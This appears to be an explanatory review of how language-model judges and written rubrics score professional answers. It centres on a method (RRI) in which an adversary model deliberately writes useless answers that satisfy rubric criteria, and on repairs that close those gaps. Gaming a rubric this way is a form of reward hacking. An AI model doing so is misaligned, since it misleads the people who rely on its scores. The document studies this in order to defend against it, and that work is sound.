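Someone still has to write the criteria. For HealthBench, a medical benchmark, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 dialogues. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) calls the cost of expert-written criteria prohibitive. Language models can write criteria cheaply, but their criteria don't reliably make judgments more accurate. When Huang and colleagues had language-model judges write a rubric before comparing two legal responses, accuracy rose by 1.3 points for GPT-4o but fell by 0.9 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 8.8 for Kimi K2.5.

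Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, try to find and repair weak criteria before an assistant trains on them. Their method, RRI, has four steps:

1. A language model called the proposer receives a general description of HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 tasks written by physicians, but sees none of the tasks. It writes a clinician's request, retrieves medical passages, and uses them to write a full task and a rubric. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points.
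2. An adversary reads the rubric and writes an answer that meets as many criteria as possible while being as useless as possible. The same model also writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric. The rubric passes if the honest answer scores at least 0.20 higher.
3. If the rubric fails, a repair step proposes new criteria. It keeps a positive criterion only if the honest answer alone meets it, and a negative one only if the adversary's answer alone does. The adversary then attacks the revised task, for up to two rounds.
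4. The assistant trains on the tasks by reinforcement learning. Another model studies the results and the successful attacks, then revises the proposer's instructions.

A response's score is the points it earns divided by the rubric's total positive points. In a task about injuries to the joint between the collarbone and breastbone, the original rubric had 19 positive points. The adversary's answer earned all 19, for a score of 1.00, while the better answer earned about 9, for 0.47. The original rubric gave credit for mentioning that a missed backward displacement matters, and the repair added 6 points for stating that about 30% of backward dislocations press on structures in the chest. After the repair, the adversary's answer scores 19/25, or 0.76, and the better one scores 15/25, or 0.60.

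The bad answer typically still scores higher, as it does here. In a run with a 9-billion-parameter assistant, repair cut the adversary's average lead from 0.43 to 0.01. Only 22% of the repaired rubrics passed the test in step 2, but RRI also trains on the ones that failed.

The method also depends on a language model to identify the better answer. Dai and colleagues had GPT-5.5 review 12,147 cases from training in which a rubric seemed to reward the wrong answer. In 17% of them, the supposedly better answer was no better. In another 14%, a criterion was wrong, out of date or too rigid. One finance rubric used an old tax rate and penalised the answer that gave the current rate.

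Dai and colleagues tested whether training on medical tasks carried over to other professions. They used PRBench Hard, which has 550 tasks in finance and law, and 40 tasks from *ProfBench* (2025), which covers chemistry, physics, finance and consulting. Experts wrote the criteria for both benchmarks. The baseline, Generation Only, trains on model-written tasks and rubrics without repairing them.

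| Qwen3.6 27B | HealthBench Professional | PRBench Hard | ProfBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.374 | 0.189 | 0.345 |
| Generation Only | 0.392 | 0.201 | 0.392 |
| RRI | 0.516 | 0.255 | 0.425 |

RRI scored 7.4 points higher than the untrained model on the finance tasks in PRBench Hard and 5.6 points higher on the legal tasks. Its lead of about 3 points over Generation Only on ProfBench is less certain because ProfBench has so few tasks.

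Repair may account for only part of these leads, because Generation Only also lacks the step that revises the proposer's instructions. In a separate test with the 9-billion-parameter model, revising the instructions raised the HealthBench Professional score from 0.424 to 0.506. Adding the adversary and repairs raised it only to 0.533.

All these scores measure the trained assistant's answers. Dai and colleagues did not test how often the repaired rubrics agree with an expert on which of two answers is better, so their results cannot be compared with the accuracies on LegalRewardBench. GPT-5.5 graded the answers in training and in the tests, but RRI still led when GPT-5.4 regraded the HealthBench Professional answers.

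### Adapt a small model or prompt a large one?

General models are more accurate in law, but much of their lead can disappear when they are used to choose among responses. Huang and colleagues had several judge models pick the best of four responses from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, using 50 questions from each of two legal benchmarks. The average score was 51.0 without selection, 52.4 with Skywork's Qwen3 reward model and 54.3 with Claude Opus 4.5. Claude led Skywork by 6.9 points on the preference pairs but by only 1.9 points here, and even the smaller lead is uncertain with so few questions.

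A small scalar model takes much less compute to run than a prompted judge. To choose the best of 16 responses, it scores each response once. A prompted judge running a knockout tournament needs 15 comparisons, or 30 if it compares each pair in both orders. At the limit of 4,096 tokens per judgment that Huang and colleagues used, 30 comparisons could generate up to about 123,000 tokens.

But the small model needs training data. Checking LegalRewardBench took 560 hours, or about 25 minutes for each pair kept. At that rate, the 1,000 to 3,000 pairs that GRAM's developers recommend would take 420 to 1,260 hours of expert time. That much work makes sense only for a developer who needs a great many judgments.

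Privacy is a reason to run a judge locally, but a local judge doesn't need special training. Qwen3 235B, which a law firm with enough hardware can run itself, scores 5.3 points below Claude Opus 4.7. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that uses 3 billion parameters per token scores 79.3%, slightly above the best published reward model. RRI can use a local 9-billion-parameter model in every role, which raised the model's HealthBench Professional score from 0.418 with Generation Only to 0.521. That version still searched the web, which could expose confidential details. Without retrieval, the score rose only from 0.381 to 0.421.

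Written criteria give experts more direct control. In one RRI task about stroke prevention, the original rubric missed a miscalculated risk score and an unjustified drug dose. After the rubric was repaired, the assistant's average reward on the task fell from 0.94 to 0.48, and a doctor could read the new criteria to see why. A doctor can't check a reward model trained on preference pairs this way. Training on a thousand bad medical or financial pairs can also reverse such a model's rankings in other fields.

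A general judge also has its own biases. ProfBench's developers had to reduce judges' bias towards responses from particular providers, though Huang and colleagues found no sign that the judges they examined favoured their own responses. Criteria are also hard to word exactly. In 29% of the cases that GPT-5.5 reviewed for Dai and colleagues, the result depended on how the judge read a loosely worded criterion. A solicitor who can recognise the better letter but cannot define what makes it better may find it easier to label pairs of letters than to write criteria.
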